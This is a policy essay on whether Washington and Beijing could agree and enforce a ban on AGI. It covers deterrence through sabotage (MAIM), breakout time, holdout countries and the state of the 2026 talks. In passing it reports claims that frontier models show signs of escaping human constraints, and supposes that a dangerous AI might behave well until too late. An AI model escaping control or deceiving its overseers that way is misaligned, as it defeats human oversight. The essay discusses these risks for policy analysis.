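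Such a threat could change China's decision. The invented payoffs used earlier for the leader and the follower were 10 for winning the race, −10 for losing it and −100 for a catastrophe. If China sees a 3% chance of catastrophe, and a 20% chance of winning if there is none, racing is worth −8.8 to it. Accepting the slowdown means a safe second place, which is worth −10, so China races. If throttling cut its chance of winning to 5%, racing would be worth −11.7, and China would do better to accept the slowdown.

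It is less clear that withholding chips is the right threat for Washington to make. *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (Trivium China, 2026) reports that, according to the American trade representative, the two sides did not discuss chip export controls at their May 2026 summit. Beijing had been restricting imports of American chips because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese ones, so threatening to withhold American chips won't achieve much. Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines and the engineers who service them would probably work better.

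The threat must also be believable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Washington enforces its existing controls only loosely, Beijing has less reason to fear new ones.

Thorbecke opposes the whole approach and wants talks on AI danger kept apart from the economic contest, because Beijing already suspects that such talks are a way to contain it. The objection has some force, since a government that joined only under pressure would look for a way out and might decide to build its own chip industry as fast as possible. But separate talks would leave Washington with little to offer or threaten if China refused.

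### Sabotage and force

The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. An AI project would be harder to stop this way. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good copy of the model. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, has seen the American and Chinese teams in war games regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

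Under the MIRI draft, a member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, if there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions are a last resort, so except in an emergency the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

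The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation or to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say the draft is explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement, and spelling out the rules may also prevent abuse. That is sensible, but a written promise won't do much to restrain a government whose citizens have just been killed. It is hard to imagine the United States keeping its promise after Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas.

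Governments have used force against weapons programmes in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Force is therefore a plausible last resort against a small country that refuses to comply with a ban, but using it against the United States or China would risk nuclear war.

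### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could nevertheless restrain great powers. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

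Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other, or lose control of it and destroy them all. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, and they can act to prevent both because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally to missiles and wider hostilities. A government that foresaw this would not try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect a moratorium to last without a threat of force behind it, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

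Critics have attacked almost every step. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single improvement obviously justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. Those supporters want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a country would need the inspections to detect what it is threatening to punish.

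Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI research carried out entirely by a large fleet of AIs is a usable red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They also argue that a red line needn't be exact. American generals, for example, have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid.

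This is a reasonable answer about red lines in general, but the proposed red line looks worse at the end of 2026 than it did in 2025. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and a rival would struggle to tell exactly when humans stopped making any of the important decisions.

A second criticism is that the threat may be too weak. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project down, because the country would have to spend heavily on protecting it. If it did so and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which presumably means war.

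The risk of war is also the main reason to doubt the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that risking such a response was more dangerous than risking American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM may require a country to attack first in order to work.

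The threat of war might still produce an agreement. Scher and Thiergart imagine an American company building an AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid war, the United States lets China monitor American data centres and perhaps gives it the previous generation of models. This scenario isn't a forecast, but it shows how the weaker power could force a deal.

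A ban would make MAIM more workable in one respect, because an undeclared data centre or a training run over an agreed limit is a much clearer reason to act than an AI that has become too good at research. For this reason, Abecassis suggests moving the red line back to chip factories and large data centres.

Protecting AI projects from theft also protects them from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM would avoid hardening projects in ways that rivals might see as an escalation. RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. Mazarr,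 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar case from American self-interest. A war with a near-equal would be so damaging that the United States gains by reassuring its rivals, as it did at times in the Cold War when it designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. Resilience is probably the safer policy while there is no ban, but under a ban it also makes a violator's data centres harder to disable.

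### Countries outside the agreement

If the United States and China enforced a ban together, few other countries could build AGI soon. Several could still matter, for different reasons:

| Countries | What they have | What might draw them in |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Chip factories, memory, chipmaking machines | Permission to keep selling to members, and security guarantees |
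| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Money, electricity, data centres full of imported chips | A continued supply of chips |
| Britain, France, Canada, Israel, India | Researchers and some AI companies | Use of chips and models, and a say in the rules |
| Russia | Nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, but few chips | Assurance that no rival will build AGI |

The main incentive for joining in the MIRI draft is access to chips, which members would by default refuse to sell to outsiders. The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries or using AI models over the internet. Access to chips and AI may be more attractive than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's help with nuclear power, since nearly every country now wants AI.

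A shortage of researchers would hinder a holdout less than a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 research staff, and quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. A rich holdout could hire many of the researchers who lost their jobs to the ban. But they would have to work with whatever chips the holdout had bought before the ban or could smuggle in afterwards, which would wear out within several years.

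Countries that refuse to join a ban are most dangerous at the beginning, while their chips are new, and again much later if better algorithms make large numbers of chips unnecessary. Between those periods, the unity of the countries enforcing the ban probably matters more than the strength of the holdout. Russia, for example, could use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack on an AGI project, and sanctions would have little effect if China kept trading with it.

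### Breakout

Breakout time is how long a country would take to build AGI after deciding to break or leave the agreement. The longer it is, the more time others have to respond, and the less a country gains by moving first.

The MIRI draft would leave most of the world's AI chips running, so a great power that broke out of the ban would not have to wait for hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If they could all work together at the speed assumed earlier, they would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. In practice it would take considerably longer, because the chips are scattered and some belong to foreign cloud companies.

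Stored weights shorten the process further. A country that kept a copy of the best model from the time of the ban could improve it instead of starting again, and could use it to help with the research. Most of the breakout time would then go to the remaining research, which might take years if governments stop development well short of AGI, or a few months if they stop just short of it.

Destroying the chips would help a lot. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry, and others would almost certainly notice. They decided against destroying the chips because the world would lose all the useful work the chips do, and they are optimistic about monitoring. Their draft instead allows limits on annual chip production, so that no country can build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. It restricts sales of chipmaking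 machines more tightly than sales of chips, because a factory can supply a violator with chips for many years.

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms treaties. Unusually, it must also hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently inoperable during those 12 months, and it is still liable to attack afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but a great power that wanted to race would keep its chips and might not give any notice.

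### Policing as AGI gets cheaper

Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would eventually require something like a worldwide police state. At first, governments would only have to watch a few companies. As chips and algorithms improved, smaller companies, then universities, and finally individuals would become able to build AGI. Governments would have to watch all of them, in every country, for as long as the ban lasted. Missing even one could defeat the ban, because anyone can copy software.

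How soon policing becomes hopeless depends on how well the ban slows research. Suppose the computing for a first AGI would cost $10 billion today (an invented figure), and policing becomes hopeless once that falls to $1 million, which Barnett thinks AGI might eventually cost. If the cost fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach $1 million in a little over eight years. If limits on research slowed the fall to a halving every five years, it would take about 66 years.

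One reply to Barnett is that people would need less surveillance if they believed AGI would kill everyone, because a taboo would form against building it, as one did against cloning people. At first, governments would have to ban only very large collections of chips. By the time smaller collections became dangerous, governments could have stopped chips from improving, and the taboo would have had years to take hold.

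Barnett accepts that such a taboo could halt AGI for decades without a world government, but thinks it unlikely, partly because the same chips run video games and other things nobody objects to. He also doubts that the whole world will ever agree that AI threatens human survival, because the arguments are speculative and a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too late.

The other reply to Barnett's objection is to limit how long the ban lasts. A ban of ten or twenty years would not require policing home computers if its limits on research held reasonably well. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, which is why their draft has no end date. Barnett's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban that leaves research unrestricted, but much weaker against a temporary ban that slows research. However, a temporary ban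 would depend on its research limits, and small-scale research is the part of a ban that inspectors are worst at checking.

### Ending a ban

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. Researchers would need a long record of solving AI safety problems, built over many years, and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need good controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

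These conditions are sensible but hard to measure. Nobody can test a method for controlling superintelligence on a real one without building it, so any agreement that the method works has to be based on weaker systems. The draft also requires the United States and China to approve any amendment. If only one of them thought the conditions had been met, the ban would continue, and that country might consider leaving. Fear of cheating could have the same effect. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

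A fixed term avoids arguments about when to end the ban, but both sides would know when the race will restart. Each would want its chips, staff and plans ready for that day, and would worry that the other might begin a few months early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. As a compromise, an AI ban could likewise run for a fixed period and then continue unless its members decided otherwise, although by then the powers might have much more to gain by letting it lapse.

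The single monitored project may be the most useful of the proposed conditions, because it would prevent a race when the ban was lifted. If both powers expected to share the results, neither would gain much by preparing in secret beforehand. But they would have to agree in advance on who would control the project.

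## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a ban on AGI. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits what anyone may develop. Many people, especially in the United States, want to slow AI down, but some of the most powerful among them oppose stopping it.

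### What each government would have to do

An American president can sign a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, which in practice takes votes from both parties. New START passed in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, but the treaty banning all nuclear tests failed in 1999 by 48 to 51. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can leave it, as Donald Trump did in 2018. Congress would probably also have to pass a law forbidding American companies to train the banned models.

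In China, a committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, but Xi Jinping and a few colleagues would make the real decision. They could probably impose a ban on Chinese companies within weeks, and they could abandon it just as quickly without telling anyone. Washington would therefore worry that Beijing was secretly cheating, while Beijing would worry that the next American president would withdraw from the agreement.

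### American support for a ban and for pacing

The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, which would require a coalition about that broad. But a one-sentence statement is easy to sign, and this one doesn't mention AGI or specify who would enforce the prohibition and what to do if China refused.

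In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't ask anyone to stop, but many of those tools would also be useful for a ban, since pacing and a ban both require ways to check what a data centre is doing.

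Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown. In a second essay in November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training runs. He still opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

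David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork that a start-up can't. But the objection is much weaker against a ban, which would forbid Anthropic's main line of work along with everyone else's.

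The administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

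Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of the stronger proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes further and would forbid superintelligence. Reason attacked it for outlawing AI already in use.

| Measure | What it would do | Force of law | Would it ban AGI or superintelligence? |
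|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | No | Superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Develop tools for slowing AI development | No | No |
| Amodei's plan | Require testing and waits, let officials block risky training | If Congress passed it | No |
| White House accord | Create safety teams, bring in auditors | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluate models, but set no binding federal safety standards | If passed | No |
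| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before release | If passed | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Put evaluators in companies, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | If passed | No, but it allows pacing |
| Sanders's bill | Forbid superintelligence | If passed | Superintelligence |

Some bills that don't impose a ban could still lead to one, because a regulator with the power to block dangerous models might block every model above a certain level. This is roughly how Tegmark hopes to stop superintelligence without defining it. The MONITOR Act is less suited to this because it requires approval before release, after the model has been built. All of these measures would bind only the United States, unless Washington used them as the basis for a treaty.

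### What Americans told pollsters

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but most of these polls don't ask about a ban. In a 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", which shows support for slowing development. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents who were somewhat concerned may not want a ban.

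The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a ban in a 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until someone had proved it safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. (Tegmark's figure of 95% against a race is apparently everyone who didn't pick that last answer, including people who were unsure.) This is good evidence that many Americans would accept a conditional ban in principle. But the institute campaigns for such a ban, and few people would say they wanted an uncontrollable AI built.

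None of these questions mentions the downsides of a ban. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the United States should sign a treaty with China forbidding both countries to build AI as capable as human experts, even if it meant slower growth and some risk that China would cheat. Support would presumably be lower than 64%, though it might still be a majority.

### The Trump administration

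Trump's position has moved, but not far. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports, so Trump had described at best part of China's position.

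On 19 November, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He and Xi hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. He has also said he wouldn't veto reasonable safeguards but objects to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

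A ban on AGI would almost certainly be such a measure. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading that week, according to the Associated Press, and much of that value must depend on models it hasn't built yet. Pacing is easier to fit within Trump's limits, because investors would still get the models, though later.

Trump's officials are at least as wary of international commitments as he is. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A ban with inspectors would clearly be a form of global governance. Trump could still overrule his advisers, and he changes his mind more readily than most presidents.

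### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders have long told officials to develop AI and keep it under control, usually in the same document. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has one article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms and building computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision.

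The warnings became much stronger in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay isn't a policy decision, but the Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials which views are acceptable, so officials can now say openly that AI might kill everyone. It would be hard to imagine China proposing a ban if they couldn't.

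The laws that China is planning fall far short of a ban. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could slow a company down, but they are not a step towards a ban, because they are meant for AI development that continues.

A ban would compete with goals set out in other official texts. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Two months later the Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips.

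A ban would conflict with one of these goals much more than the other. China could put AI into nine-tenths of its economy with the models it already has, or slightly better ones, so a ban on AGI wouldn't necessarily stop the "AI Plus" plan. Self-reliance in chips is harder to reconcile with a ban, because the MIRI draft would freeze chip manufacturing while China is behind. American pressure makes self-reliance more important to Beijing. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus among Chinese commentators in July was that further American controls would only push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient.

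Beijing also objects to exclusive AI agreements among small groups of countries. On 16 November, asked about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South. It might therefore be embarrassed by a ban that gave Washington and Beijing vetoes over everyone else's research. But China already accepts a similar privilege in its UN veto, so the embarrassment might not stop it from agreeing.

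### The talks so far

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, the governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again until Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026.

| Meeting | Who met | What they agreed about AI |
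|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To hold talks between the two governments |
| United States, 19–20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with their teams | First session of talks, in which the Americans proposed an alert system |
| Washington, 23–25 September | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account |

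In a short announcement after the May summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent described a narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. According to The Wire China, American media reported three planned topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools. Only the first has much to do with AGI, and the two governments could discuss all three without considering a limit on training.

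In September the two governments announced the dialogue in almost identical words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
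| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Neither text mentions limits, standards, inspections or a slowdown. The Chinese version kept "AI", even though the White House said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". This difference matters little for a dialogue but would matter a lot for a treaty. Official American usage now applies "super intelligence" to all AI, so a treaty against superintelligence would need another term for what it bans.

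The incident channel is also undefined. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. Two months later, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

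The choice of negotiators suggests what the talks are for. China's Commerce Ministry described the September session as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent and He have the advantage of being close to their presidents. But a deal negotiated through the trade talks can fail because of an unrelated dispute, such as one over soybeans, and a ban would need people who understand data centres and nuclear deterrence.

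Chinese negotiators wanted the November session to deal with specifics. They told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account run by China's state broadcaster, that there had been very little time in September. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out three possible subjects: a common scale of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control; a reporting system with deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report; and a wider framework with more countries.

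The first two subjects on that list would be a sensible place to start for anyone who wanted a ban, though a ban itself isn't on it. The two governments would have to agree on what "loss of control" means before they could agree on what to forbid to prevent it. A duty to report a runaway model, with a penalty for failing to do so, would be the first binding rule between them on frontier AI.

It is unclear how much of this Washington and Beijing have discussed. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US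 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed to have humans involved in any major military operation, and that this had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before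 the summit, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

The military promise is worth having, but it limits the use of AI, not its development. Both countries could keep it and still race to build AGI. None of these public accounts mentions any discussion of limits on development. Trump did say that he and Xi had talked about "SI", but he may use that term for existing AI, such as chatbots.

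The next steps that outsiders have suggested are also modest. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could build trust and institutions first, since the federal government may move slowly. California can regulate the companies within its borders, including many of the most important ones, but it can't sign a treaty with China.

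### The United Nations and Paris

Other governments are also acting on AI, but they cannot bind Washington or Beijing. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could include a ban, but Guterres did not ask for one. The United States, which has a veto in the Security Council, also rejects global governance of AI.

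The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is weaker still. Six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which suggests that the agreement requires little they weren't already willing to do.

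### Optimists and pessimists

Those who are hopeful about the talks usually point to shared vulnerability. In May the Carnegie Endowment argued that Trump was right to raise AI in Beijing, even though past talks had given reason for scepticism. American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same, so each country had reason to fear the other's. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, thought that building institutions to deal with such vulnerabilities was one of the summit's profound but less noticed achievements. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

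These arguments support incident channels, joint testing and perhaps pacing. A government that fears Chinese hackers using AI may want better AI of its own, so shared vulnerability to misuse is a poor argument for giving up AGI. The argument for a ban works only if both governments fear their own AI systems.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Washington and Beijing fear different things. Cooperation on a strategic technology is already hard, he said in May in News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), and it is harder when the two sides lack a shared view of the problem. Some Americans worry about superintelligence, whereas Chinese officials and researchers have talked more about social stability, misinformation and chatbots that produce forbidden content. The *Qiushi* essay weakens Ding's point, since it describes much the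 same danger as the American statement of 2025. But Trump's advisers don't seem to share that view of the danger, so the two sides still seem to disagree, though not in the way Ding described.

Goldstein and Salib's point that China won't accept second place is another reason for pessimism. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, argued that readers shouldn't expect the two leaders to slow down AI but shouldn't rule it out either.

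The optimists are probably right that the two governments will keep talking and may agree on some useful safety measures. But for now, the pessimists have a much stronger case that the two won't agree to a ban. A ban didn't appear on any published agenda in the seven months after the May summit.

### How long a treaty might take

A treaty could also come too late. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In the project's Plan A scenario, Washington and Beijing do not reach a deal until 2029.

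Earlier treaties give a rough idea of how long the negotiations might take:

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | 3 months |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | 1 year |
| Missile treaty of 1972 | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | 3 years |
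| Partial test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | 5 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |

The median is a little under three years. If talks on a ban opened in January 2027 and took that long, the two presidents would sign in late 2029, and the Senate would vote later. The table includes only talks that succeeded, so the real outlook is worse than it suggests.

The naval treaty shows that rivals can move much faster. The American Secretary of State opened that conference by naming the ships each country should scrap, and the delegates settled the main points within weeks. But the countries all wanted to save money, and the treaty didn't need inspectors.

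Any probability here is a guess. There is perhaps a one in fifty chance that the two governments sign a binding ban on AGI by the end of 2028, and the chance of a specific commitment to pace development, such as a minimum wait before using a new model to build the next, might be one in eight. Most of that probability comes from the possibility of a frightening accident or a president suddenly deciding he wants a historic deal. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the known unfinished business is tariffs.
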